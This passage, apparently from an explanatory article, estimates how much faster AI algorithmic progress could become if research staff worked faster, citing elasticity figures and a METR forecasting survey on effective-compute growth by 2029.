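If progress rises with the speed of labour at a constant elasticity, the 40-fold figure implies an elasticity of 0.19 and the fivefold figure implies 0.43. If staff really worked four times as fast, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast by Redwood Research's. If the discovery of algorithms sped up by the same factors, a 1,000-fold gain would take between 3.5 and 4.8 years instead of 6.3, provided that staff and computing power kept growing as before.

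Forecasters have considered larger changes possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions) gave a median chance of 8%. If algorithmic efficiency alone improved three times as fast as it has, a 1,000-fold gain would take about two years.
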